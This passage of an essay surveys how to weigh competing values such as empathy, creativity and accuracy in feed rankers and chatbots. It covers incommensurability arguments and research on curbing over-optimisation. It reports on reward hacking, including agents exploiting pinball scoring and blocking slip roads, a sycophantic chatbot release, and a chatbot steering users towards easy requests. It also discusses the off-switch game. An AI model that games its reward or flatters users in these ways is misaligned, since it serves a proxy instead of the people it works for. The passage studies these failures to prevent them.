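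Researchers usually set the weights of these social terms by hand, as Mehta and Shah note in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026). Mehta and Shah instead estimated a weight for guilt from data on 40 people. Agents trained with it chose the safe option in a lottery game 45.9% of the time, close to the human rate of 48.4%. A weight estimated this way can make an agent behave as people do, but it can't show whether people feel the right amount of guilt.

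All these agents operate in small simulated worlds where rewards are counted in apples or points. A chatbot has no comparable measure of how its advice affects other people, such as the user's sister.

### Five ways to combine the scores

None of these experiments measured empathy, creativity and cooperation in the same system, so they don't show how much of one to trade for another. A designer can choose among several rules for weighing them, which require different kinds of knowledge.

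| Rule | How it chooses | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | The highest weighted sum | How much of one good is worth a unit of another, in every case |
| Minimum levels | The best on one good among replies that reach a set level on the others | What level is enough, and what to do if no reply reaches it |
| Strict priority | The best on the most important good, with the others breaking ties | The order of importance, and how small a difference counts as a tie |
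| Weights set by each user | The highest weighted sum with the user's own numbers | How to turn a user's wishes into numbers, and whom else the reply affects |
| Weights that depend on context | The highest weighted sum with numbers that change with the situation | Which weights suit which situations, and how to recognise them |

Fixed weights are easy to build and inspect, but they require the most knowledge. Using them means assuming that the goods can be measured on one scale, which some philosophers deny, and that the same rate of exchange between them applies everywhere. The three games suggest that the rate differs even among simple simulations.

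With minimum levels, nobody has to decide how much creativity a given amount of empathy is worth. A designer who wants the most creative funeral poem with at least 3 for empathy gets the middle one. If she raises the minimum to 5, she gets the tender poem, which scores 0 for creativity, so a small error in setting the minimum can greatly change the result. Minimum levels suit accuracy better than empathy, because a developer can check answers against known facts. For example, she could require a warm model to make no more medical errors than the original. Optimisation will tend to leave a good at its minimum if raising it further would reduce what is being optimised, so the minimum has to be a level that people would be content with.

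Strict priority works well when the most important good is nearly yes-or-no. A chatbot that put truth first and warmth second would rule out false replies to a sad user, then choose the kindest of the true ones. The rule is much less sensible when scores are finely graded, because a reply that scored 9.01 for accuracy would beat a far kinder one that scored 9.00, though the difference might be only noise.

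Letting users set the weights respects differences in taste. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want people to decide for themselves what a system should help them become, and warn that designers who build in a hidden idea of the good life risk paternalism. But in the slider experiments on X, people's settings only loosely matched their values, and a user who turns up warmth may lose accuracy without choosing to. Users also shouldn't decide alone how much cooperation counts, because advice about a quarrel affects the other person too.

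Weights that depend on context could favour originality more in a brainstorming session than in a letter to a bereaved friend. But one situation can call for more of two goods at once. Sad users may need warmth most, yet warm models lost the most accuracy on their questions. The system also has to judge the situation from what it can see. In Mohamed and colleagues' river game, agents that predicted how the others would fare shared the work fairly when they could see the whole map. When they could see only the area around them, they reacted to inequalities that weren't there, and cooperation collapsed.

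A developer can combine these rules. She might set a minimum for accuracy, let users choose how warm or original the replies should be, and give other people's interests a weight that users can't reduce to zero. She then has fewer weights to choose than if she combined everything into a single weighted sum, but she still has to decide how many errors are acceptable and how much other people's interests count.

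## Are there values that no numerical trade-off can capture?

Some philosophers deny that goods such as empathy and creativity always have a rate of exchange that fixed weights could express. They call such values incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that her fellow philosophers use the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Critics of feeds and chatbots often run three claims together:

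- Some values are hard to measure. No sensor records friendship, and a survey captures it badly.
- Some values share no common scale. A person who knew everything about two options might still be unable to rank them, because neither is better and they are not equal.
- Putting a price on some values damages them. A man who works out what payment would make up for losing a friend may already be a worse friend, even if his sums are right.

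A value can be hard to measure and still have a scale. Stars were always at some distance from us, for example, although astronomers could not measure the distance to any of them until the nineteenth century. Weak survey predictions and noisy clicks are measurement problems, so better data would reduce them. But if there is no rate at which one value trades against another, better data could not supply one, and it could worsen the damage done by putting numbers on those values.

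### A choice between two careers

The best-known argument against a common scale comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts his example of someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Suppose Maya has offers of £60,000 a year from a law firm and £35,000 from an orchestra. After long thought, she judges that neither job is better.

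The jobs might simply be equal, like two ten-pound notes. To test this, the firm raises its offer by £500. If the two jobs had been equal, the rise would settle the matter, just as an extra penny would make one pile of money larger. But Maya is as torn as before. The argument, which Chang named the small-improvement argument, runs as follows:

1. The law job is neither better nor worse than the orchestra job.
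2. The law job with an extra £500 is better than the original law job.
3. The law job with an extra £500 is not better than the orchestra job.
4. So the law job and the orchestra job are not equally good either.

No single set of numbers fits these judgements. If both jobs score 70, the improved law job must score more than 70, which ranks it above the orchestra job.

Maya's judgements conflict with an axiom of utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if she were maximising the average of a utility function, which gives every outcome one number. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists the conditions as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Completeness requires a person to rank any two options, with a tie counting as a ranking. Maya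 has what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap, since she neither prefers one job to the other nor regards them as tied. They cite experiments which found that some people's preferences are incomplete.

Reward models for chatbots also rely on the assumption of completeness, because they give every answer a score. Suppose raters split evenly between a tender funeral poem and a startling one, so the model learns to score them equally. Someone then fixes a clumsy line in the tender poem, and 88% of raters prefer the corrected poem to the original, so the model scores it 2 points higher. The model must then predict that 88% will also prefer the corrected poem to the startling one. Raters who were torn between tenderness and originality might still split evenly. But so might raters who were never torn, if half of them cared only about tenderness and half only about originality. Comparisons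 pooled from many people can't show whether each person is torn or the group is divided.

### Incomparable, on a par or vague?

Philosophers disagree about what Maya's case shows, and only some of their answers deny completeness.

| View | What it implies about Maya's two jobs | Is completeness true? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability (Raz) | Neither is better, they are not equal, and nothing else relates their overall value | No |
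| Parity (Chang) | They are comparable, but in a fourth way: they are "on a par" | No, because the axiom allows only better, worse and equal |
| Vagueness (John Broome) | Better, worse or equal does apply, but it is indeterminate which | Yes |
| Ignorance | One of the three applies, and Maya doesn't know which | Yes |

Chang defends parity by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is plainly less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that one small step along the line can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo.

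That reasoning resembles an old puzzle about baldness. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet a man who loses enough hairs ends up bald. Small steps may add up in the same way in Chang's line of sculptors. Defenders of the vagueness view take the comparison further, because "better" may have borderline cases just as "bald" does. Their view assumes little that is new, since everyone already accepts that words can be vague. Broome also argues, more technically, that vagueness rules out incommensurability, but his argument depends on a principle to which other philosophers have offered many counterexamples.

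The disagreement affects how a chatbot should advise Maya. If she lacks information, it should help her find out more about each job. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that two options are on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either. If the jobs are on a par in this sense, more research won't settle the question, and a chatbot that recommended the law firm because it scored 7.31 to the orchestra's 7.28 would be treating a reasonable choice as a mistake. Nobody can tell from Maya's behaviour which of the four views is right, because under all of them she will eventually accept one of the jobs.

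### A complete ranking without a number

A person can also rank every option and still have no utility function. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard example in 1954. A designer who gives accuracy strict priority over warmth has preferences with the same structure, if both qualities can vary continuously. The designer can rank any two replies, so the preferences are complete, but they violate the continuity axiom because the slightest gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of warmth.

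Suppose some function gave each reply a number that matched this order. At each level of accuracy, a warm reply must score higher than a cold one, which leaves an interval between their scores. At any higher level of accuracy, both replies must score above that interval, so the intervals for different levels never overlap. Every interval contains at least one fraction, such as 3/8, so each level of accuracy would have a fraction to itself. But the levels of accuracy form a continuous line, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that such a line has more points than there are fractions, so the function can't exist.

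Debreu's result rules out a single score for strict priorities among continuous quantities, but it matters little in practice for feeds and chatbots because computers store scores to a limited number of digits. A designer might want to rank responses by accuracy and use warmth only to break ties. If both run from 0 to 10 and accuracy moves in steps of 0.01, a weighted sum that counts accuracy more than a thousand times as much as warmth gives exactly that order. A program can also compare accuracy first and warmth second without combining them.

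### When the comparison is the offence

Some people say that one value is infinitely more important than another, and are offended if anyone compares them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers an explanation in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argues that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees: they use a tool, love a friend, respect a stranger and admire a painting. Price suits things people value for use, so someone who puts any price on a friend is valuing the friend in the wrong way.

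Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, tested how people react to such comparisons. They call anything a community treats as too important to trade a "sacred value", and exchanging it for something ordinary, usually money, a "taboo trade-off". In their first experiment, students from political groups judged ordinary purchases, such as food and house cleaning, and banned ones, such as votes, organs and adoption rights. Banned purchases caused much more outrage (4.48 against 2.68), though hardly any among libertarians.

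In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on equipment and doctors' salaries. In another, he had one liver for two dying boys, so he had to weigh one life against another, which the researchers call a tragic trade-off. The table shows average outrage at Robert on a scale from 1 to 7.

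| Robert's decision | Made quickly | Made after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Money or Johnny: spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Money or Johnny: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Two boys: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Two boys: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |

When Robert had to choose between Johnny's life and money, saving Johnny after long thought caused more than twice as much outrage as saving him quickly. People were offended partly because he had weighed a child's life against money. When he had to choose between two boys, they judged him less harshly if he had thought for a long time. Tetlock and colleagues connect this to Raz's idea of constitutive incommensurability, which they summarise as "to compare is to destroy". On this view, refusing to make certain comparisons is part of what it means to be a friend or a parent.

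These reactions differ from Maya's difficulty in choosing, since many people find it easy to refuse to sell a child. Hanselmann and Tanner proposed in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that sacred values can make decisions easier because people exclude them from trade-offs. In their two experiments, difficulty and negative feelings followed different patterns. Finding a comparison offensive is therefore poor evidence that the options have no common scale.

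Outrage also doesn't prove that the comparison is wrong. Better equipment might save several other children, and someone who refuses to think about the money fails to consider them. Tetlock and colleagues also note that sacred values are what communities profess, and that people's choices may not match. Tetlock writes in *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003) that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as routine or tragic. A company that weighed the income from diet advertisements against the harm to users with eating disorders could exploit this by describing the decision as a balance between two kinds of user welfare.

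### Adopting the measure as the value

Measuring something can also change what people want, even when nobody finds the measurement offensive. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a couple on holiday who refused to go to the opera because it would leave them short of their Fitbit step goals. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship; the step count was clearer than anything else they cared about.

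He defines value capture as what happens when someone with rich or still-forming values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, and lets that version dominate their decisions without adapting it. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says that "the simplified version takes over". One of his other examples is a person who joins Twitter to connect with people and ends up chasing likes.

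Nguyen draws some of his evidence from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began to rank the schools, students had to ask themselves what they wanted from a legal education, because some schools specialised in research, some in corporate work and some in serving poor communities. Once the rankings appeared, most students seemed to assume they should attend the highest-ranked school that would accept them. Most schools dropped their distinctive missions, because pursuing them lowered a school's rank.

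People can use a measure without being captured by it. A woman who wants to feel less stiff might count her steps for three months, ask herself whether she feels better, and stop counting if she doesn't. She still judges the step count against her fuller idea of health. Nguyen contrasts this with people who keep describing their values in the same words but judge their success by the measure. He calls this application capture, and it could be hard for a platform to detect. Someone might keep saying on questionnaires that she values friendship while judging each post by the number of likes it gets. Her stated values would look stable, but her clicks and her ratings of particular posts would have shifted towards what the platform counts.

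Nguyen doesn't think that value capture is always wrong. People buy step counters because they want the motivation, and a clear target helps them act. His main objection is that institutions design measures that work the same way everywhere, whereas people do better with values they have adjusted to their own lives. He was miserable when he tried to climb ever harder grades as a rock climber, and happy once he looked for elegant climbs instead. The 19 value sliders tested on X could have the same fault, since they offer everyone the same list. But the man who raised the achievement slider to find posts about AI was using the tool for his own purpose, which is closer to controlled use than to capture.

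### The case against a single utility function

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, have used these arguments against objectives that give every outcome a single number. Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about which populations are better than others. An invented example shows how the simplest theorem works. In it, welfare above zero means that a life is worth living.

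| Population | People and welfare |
|---|---|
| A | A million people at 100 |
| B | The same million at 101, plus a vast number of others at 1 |
| C | As many people as in B, all at 2 |
| D | As many people as in B, all at 3 |

B seems at least as good as A, because it makes the original people happier and adds lives worth living. C seems at least as good as B if the added group is large enough, because it removes a huge inequality, and the total loss is small and falls on a relatively small share of people. D is better than C because everyone is happier. So D is better than A. But many people also believe that some flourishing population, possibly A, is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. A function that scores all four populations must violate at least one of these principles.

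Eckersley argues that learning the function from people's judgements doesn't help, because those judgements contain the same circle. He suggests that a system should sometimes treat two outcomes as incommensurate, and proves that at least two links in the circle must be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would determine it. A system could also assign probabilities to which outcome is better. In a circle of n steps, at least one principle would then have a probability of at least 1/n of being violated, which is at least 25% for the four-step circle here.

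Someone could also give up one of the principles, as some philosophers do. Eckersley thinks designers would be irresponsible to do this while people disagree so much about which one to abandon. His argument matters most for systems that allocate medical care or make other decisions about who lives, and less for feeds, which don't choose between populations. He expects similar conflicts among freedom, knowledge and fairness, but he does not prove they exist.

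Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to utility functions more broadly. A common argument for complete preferences is that people without them can lose out through a series of trades. Maya might swap the improved law offer for the orchestra job, since she prefers neither, and then swap the orchestra job for the original law offer. She would be £500 a year worse off, though she disliked neither swap. But she can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a rational agent need not have complete preferences. Maya's rule requires remembering past offers, however, which a system that ranks every feed from scratch could not do.

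Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see a use for gaps in an AI system's own preferences. A chatbot that maximised its total reward across all conversations would have a reason to steer users towards requests that are easy to satisfy. If it could not compare success at one kind of task with success at another, it would have no such reason, though it could still do each task well. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build such a system at scale.

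### Recording why people value something

A ranking also leaves out people's reasons. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a woman who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. Written principles can be too vague to determine what an AI should do. A chatbot told to "be helpful" could respond to a student's take-home exam by answering the questions, refusing, or explaining the ideas without giving answers.

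Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record what a value is for and how it relates to others. The name comes from the philosophical distinction between thin concepts, such as "better", and thick ones, such as "honest", which describe something as well as praising it. An assistant with such a model might learn that a user who asks about health wants energy and joy rather than the longest possible life.

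Reasons can sometimes settle a conflict between values without an exchange rate. If honesty conflicts with tact, a person may find that she cares about both because she respects the people she talks to, and that respect may help her decide when to be blunt. A more precise weight on honesty could not give a designer that guidance. But a thick model needs rules about what counts as a value. One method that Edelman and colleagues describe excludes anything people want only as a means, such as acquiring wealth, but wealth is one of the 19 values on the sliders, so somebody has to decide whether it counts. They acknowledge that their approach is "still mostly theoretical", and the system still has to act when reasons don't settle a conflict.

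### Every feed puts something first

A feed has to put one post first, even when two posts serve values that can't be measured on a common scale. If it ranks a post that scores 4 for caring above an otherwise identical post that scores 6 for achievement, it acts as if caring counted at least one and a half times as much. A designer who refuses to state a weight therefore still makes a trade-off that affects users, and users can't challenge the weight because it isn't written down.

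Public bodies already accept numerical trade-offs for life and health. Eckersley mentions that Britain's National Health Service puts a value on each year of life gained, adjusted for its quality, and that the US Environmental Protection Agency puts a money value on reducing the risk of death. Both practices look like taboo trade-offs. If the agencies stopped, they would still choose some treatments and safety rules over others, but with less scrutiny.

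This shows that a system can't stay neutral by avoiding numbers, but not that every pair of options has a common scale. Maya will take one of the jobs, but an observer would be wrong to conclude that she thought it better. A system can also respond to a gap without picking the option with the higher score. Eckersley's options include asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better alternative. A chatbot can easily ask Maya what matters to her. A feed can't ask about every pair of posts, but it could vary which kind it shows first.

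### A range of weights

A designer can represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one, and treat an option as better only if every function in the set scores it higher. For example, Maya might think money and security should count for 40% to 60% of her decision, and artistic satisfaction for the rest.

| Job | Money and security | Artistic satisfaction | Total at 40% | Total at 60% |
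|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestra | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Law | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Law with £500 more | 8.1 | 4 | 5.64 | 6.46 |
| Law with a very large rise | 11 | 4 | 6.8 | 8.2 |

The extra £500 makes the law job better than it was at every weight, but whether it is better than the orchestra still depends on the weight. With the very large rise, the law job is better than the orchestra at every weight in the range. These numbers reproduce all of Maya's judgements, which no single utility function could do. The small-improvement argument therefore rules out giving every option a single score, but not using numbers.

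An engineer can easily lose the gap by accident. If they take the midpoint of Maya's range, 50%, the two original jobs tie at 6 and the extra £500 decides the choice. The range also needs limits, and a limit of 40% may be as hard to justify as a single weight. If "better" is vague, the limits will be vague too.

### When the formula is the problem

Some arguments that values are incommensurable show only that a weighted sum fails, which is no evidence that every function would. No weights would select the middle funeral poem, but multiplying the scores did. A formula with a term for combinations of values could likewise express wishes that the separate sliders on X miss. If someone can consistently rank a finite list of options, a utility function for them exists, because the worst option can be scored 1, the next 2, and so on.

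A function that can take any form may fit a person's behaviour without helping to predict what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more, but a function that gives 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else fits her behaviour just as well, and it would be useless for predicting what she wants next. Designers need simple functions to learn from limited data, and a simple function may leave out the combinations and reasons that people care about. The reply that some function can capture these values is therefore stronger in principle than it is for anyone building a feed.

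Using a range of weights or a cleverer formula does not answer the claim that putting a number on a value can damage it, because someone who objects to a single number for friendship will object just as much to a range. The damage probably depends on who sees the number. A weight hidden in a platform's code is unlikely to change what a user thinks friendship is, whereas a count of likes under every photograph might. But users can't object to weights that are kept secret, and when a platform publishes its weights, as X has done, everyone who posts can tailor their posts to them.

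## What can be done besides choosing a better objective?

Any objective will leave out things that people value. Besides choosing the objective, designers decide how long to keep it, how literally the system should take it and how hard the system should pursue it. People outside the company can take over some of these decisions.

### Revising the objective as the system runs

A system that pursues one incomplete proxy indefinitely may deplete everything the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider cases where a person can replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the system off.

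Without further assumptions, the safest choice is to switch it off at once, because a feed could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for one the proxy counts. The designer includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those that currently add most utility per unit of resource. Any small gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility too. Before the system moves far, the designer works out the sensitivities again and writes a new proxy. This works if

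speed of change × time between revisions < distance over which the current proxy is safe

Platforms revise their formulas often, but harm can appear slowly. Facebook took three years to correct how its "meaningful social interactions" metric ranked political posts.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by also limiting side effects. At each revision, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds all the others constant. They prove that this leads to the best possible state. The table applies the method to the earlier feed example, in which the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100.

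| Proxy counts | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Revenue and well-being | 5.5 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 18.95 |
| Quality and diversity | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 19.9 |
| Revenue and quality | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Utility never falls and reaches its maximum after four revisions. But two of the four proxies count well-being, which the designers originally left out because it was hard to measure. The model limits how many attributes a proxy can contain at once, but assumes the designer can observe all of them and knows how much each one matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is difficult to stop a system from affecting a large and unknown set of things. The system must also not interfere with the revisions.

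### Treating the objective as evidence

A system could also treat its objective as a clue to what the designer meant. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and others proposed this in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They assume that designers choose objectives that work well in the situations they have in mind:

P(proxy | true goal) ∝ e^(β × true value the proxy achieves in those situations)

Here β measures how good designers are at choosing a proxy. The system then infers from the proxy which goals could have led someone to write it.

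Suppose an engineer studies a network where nearly every post comes from a friend, then writes a ranking formula that rewards replies. She might want to help friends talk, or to start as many conversations as possible. Both goals would have produced much the same feed on that network, so the formula doesn't show which one she had in mind. Later the network fills with strangers arguing about politics. A system that takes the formula literally will promote the arguments, while a cautious system that treats both goals as possible will hold back or ask her which she meant.

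The researchers tested the idea in small simulated worlds. In one, a designer rewarded a robot for crossing grass and dirt to reach a target, but hadn't thought about lava. A robot that followed the reward literally could walk into the lava, whereas a cautious one using inverse reward design mostly avoided it. The same caution would make a system avoid unfamiliar things that people would like. The method also needs a list of possible goals that includes the right one.

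Inverse reward design corrects honest mistakes in writing an objective, but a company that rewards replies in its feed to sell more advertising may have written the objective it intended. Working out the designer's intentions doesn't help users if the designer wasn't trying to serve them.

Assistance games are models in which a system and a person both want whatever is best for the person, but only she knows what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and others, shows why such a system would let her overrule it. Suppose a chatbot could send a woman daily reminders to practise Spanish. It estimates an 80% chance that the reminders would be worth 10 to her and a 20% chance that they would annoy her and be worth −20.

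- If it sends them without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- If it asks and she answers correctly, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Asking is better because she can refuse the reminders if they would annoy her. But the chatbot gains nothing by asking when it is already certain, and it does better not to ask if she answers wrongly more than a third of the time. People's answers may be least reliable where they are needed most, since participants in the experiments on advice preferred replies that made them less willing to apologise. The basic model also assumes her goals stay the same, so it doesn't solve the case of Bob, whose preferences changed because of what the system showed him.

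### Why weak incentives can work better

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a reason to use weaker incentives when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. A teacher, for example, can prepare pupils for a test or encourage their curiosity. Suppose she is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. The school can then ask for a sensible mixture. In the simplest version of the model, even a small bonus for test scores gives her a reason to spend all her time on the test. If the school needs both kinds of teaching, it may do best to pay no bonus, even if test scores measure preparation perfectly.

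This argument applies to a platform's engineers and creators, who may care about quality without being paid for it. For instance, a company could stop tying bonuses to time spent. The argument doesn't apply to a ranking formula, which scores posts only by its weights. If its only positive weight is on clicks, halving that weight leaves the order of posts unchanged. To make the system optimise less hard, designers have to change how it chooses posts.

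### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such rule, called quantilisation, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts with a trusted source of actions, such as things a person might plausibly do. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

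Suppose a feed must pick one of 1,000 posts whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The scores are accurate for 999 of them, but the top-scoring post is a convincing fraud whose true value is −100.

| How the feed chooses | Chance of picking the fraud | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any post at random | 0.1% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 9.5 | 8.4 |
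| At random from the top 1% | 10% | 9.95 | −1.0 |
| The highest score | 100% | 10 | −100 |

Picking at random from the top 10% can make any post at most ten times as likely as it was under the trusted source, so the expected harm is at most ten times as great. More generally, picking from the top fraction q multiplies the expected harm by at most 1/q, even if nobody knows which post is the fraud.

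An engineer who saw only the scores would still be tempted to narrow the selection from 10% to 1%. *Embedded Agency* calls quantilisation risky because narrowing the selection seems to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

The limit also applies to each choice separately, so it multiplies over a series of choices. If a feed picks each of 20 posts separately from the top tenth, a particular run of 20 distressing posts could be up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under random choice. MIRI reports that quantilisers do badly in repeated games and that their results depend on the trusted source. If ordinary posts are often harmful, a limit of ten times the ordinary harm gives users little protection.

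*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on how the proxy errs. The guarantee holds up well if the proxy mostly overrates actions, but it weakens the more the proxy can underrate good ones. If there is no limit to the underrating, only imitating the trusted source has any guarantee. Clicks can both overrate a quarrel and underrate a quiet post about a friend's illness.

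Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks, with recordings of human players as the trusted source. Systems that maximised the proxy exploited it every time. In pinball, for example, one trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely. Quantilisers beat these systems on all three tasks, but clearly beat imitation of the players on only one, which involved a hopping robot. In pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

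Chatbots can use a similar rule. In soft best-of-n sampling, a model writes several answers and a program picks one at random, favouring high scores:

probability of picking an answer ∝ e^(β × score)

A β near zero makes every answer about equally likely to be selected, and a very large β always selects the top-scoring answer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to find the β at which the true reward peaks. However, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found only modest protection in models that control robots. With 75 candidates, no single β was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

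*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps the rule of choosing the highest-scoring answer but subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that look atypical. This should catch strange answers that the reward model overrates. It could also penalise original answers, such as a startling funeral poem, because they are atypical too.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers already penalise chatbots for moving away from their starting model. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain when such a penalty works. They call a measure a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward under a trusted policy. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. A system that maximised average speed learned to block motorway slip roads, which kept the motorway moving while cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely. Human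 drivers rarely do this, so the correlation had barely been tested in that situation.

Suppose that the new policy never does anything the trusted policy would never do. The true reward is then certain to improve if

gain in the proxy > √(1 − r²) × distance from the trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues measure the gain in standard deviations and the distance as the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This penalises sharp increases in rare behaviour more than the usual KL penalty does. If a policy makes an event 100 times as likely, it counts as about 4.6 in the KL divergence and 99 in the chi-squared divergence.

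The gain can never exceed the distance. With r = 0.8, the gain must be more than 60% of the distance, which leaves some room to improve. With r = 0.2, it must be more than 98%. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predicted survey answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with real ones. If its predictions correlate no better with users' values, the guarantee would allow almost no change to the feed.

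Laidlaw and colleagues compare the situations that two policies lead to, as well as their individual actions. If a program gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin each time, every dose is close to normal practice, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far from the healthy range.

The table gives the true reward in their experiments, where higher is better.

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
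|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every system ended up worse than the trusted policy. The chi-squared penalty made every system better than that policy, though the pandemic program achieved only about a ninth of the possible gain. For the chatbot, the chi-squared penalty did barely better than the usual one. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the best penalty strength, which they found using the true reward, something a real designer couldn't do.

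In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider the method's worst-case protection weak. They train a system to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their approach improved worst-case results in five simulated environments, but the designer still has to supply the correlation.

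A feed's designer would also need to find a policy worth trusting. The obvious candidate, a chronological feed, showed people a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources in Meta's 2020 tests.

### Written principles

A developer can describe good behaviour in words instead of relying on users' ratings. Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude chatbots, published in January 2026, mostly explains values and the reasons for them, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted person who cares about them, because they get something valuable and not because they feel compelled. It accepts reliance that users would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want a lesson in writing it. Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, models should not flatter users or encourage isolation and emotional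 reliance.

Principles like these can address harms that ratings miss. The woman who skipped her sister's graduation dinner might give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer, but a written principle can require the chatbot to consider her sister too.

Training a model to follow principles still involves scores. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles, and developers train it on the improved versions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and developers use its choices to train a reward model. Anthropic says that Claude now uses its constitution to write training examples and rank possible responses. The proxy is now a model's judgement of what fits the principles instead of what users like, and a chatbot can over-optimise that too.

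Other signals can also outweigh written principles. OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The rule didn't prevent the failure, partly because OpenAI's release tests didn't check whether the model followed it.

Laukkonen and colleagues observe that principle-based methods still mostly aim at preventing harm, though developers could also use them to encourage virtues. Encouraging virtues risks paternalism, so a chatbot that urges a man to see his friends is easier to justify if he has asked it to help him be less isolated.

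### Letting users choose who ranks their feed

On Bluesky, a social network similar to X, anyone can build a feed and offer it to other users. When someone opens one of these feeds, the app gets a list of posts from the builder's server and displays them in that order. A birdwatching club could show only photographs of birds, and a local newspaper could favour posts about its town.

Letting outside developers build feeds makes ranking depend less on a company's need for engagement. A developer who doesn't sell advertising has less reason to keep people scrolling, and users can leave a bad feed without leaving their friends. Developers can also draw on public posts from across the network, whereas the value sliders tested on X could only reorder posts that X had already selected.

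But each builder still needs a way to choose posts. Kleinberg and colleagues' warning about well-meaning browser plug-ins applies here too, because a feed that ranks by likes and replies inherits the faults of those signals. Somebody also has to pay for the servers, and a popular feed could start to carry advertisements. Letting people choose their feeds also doesn't protect others from the effects when somebody chooses a hostile one.

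### Lawsuits and regulation

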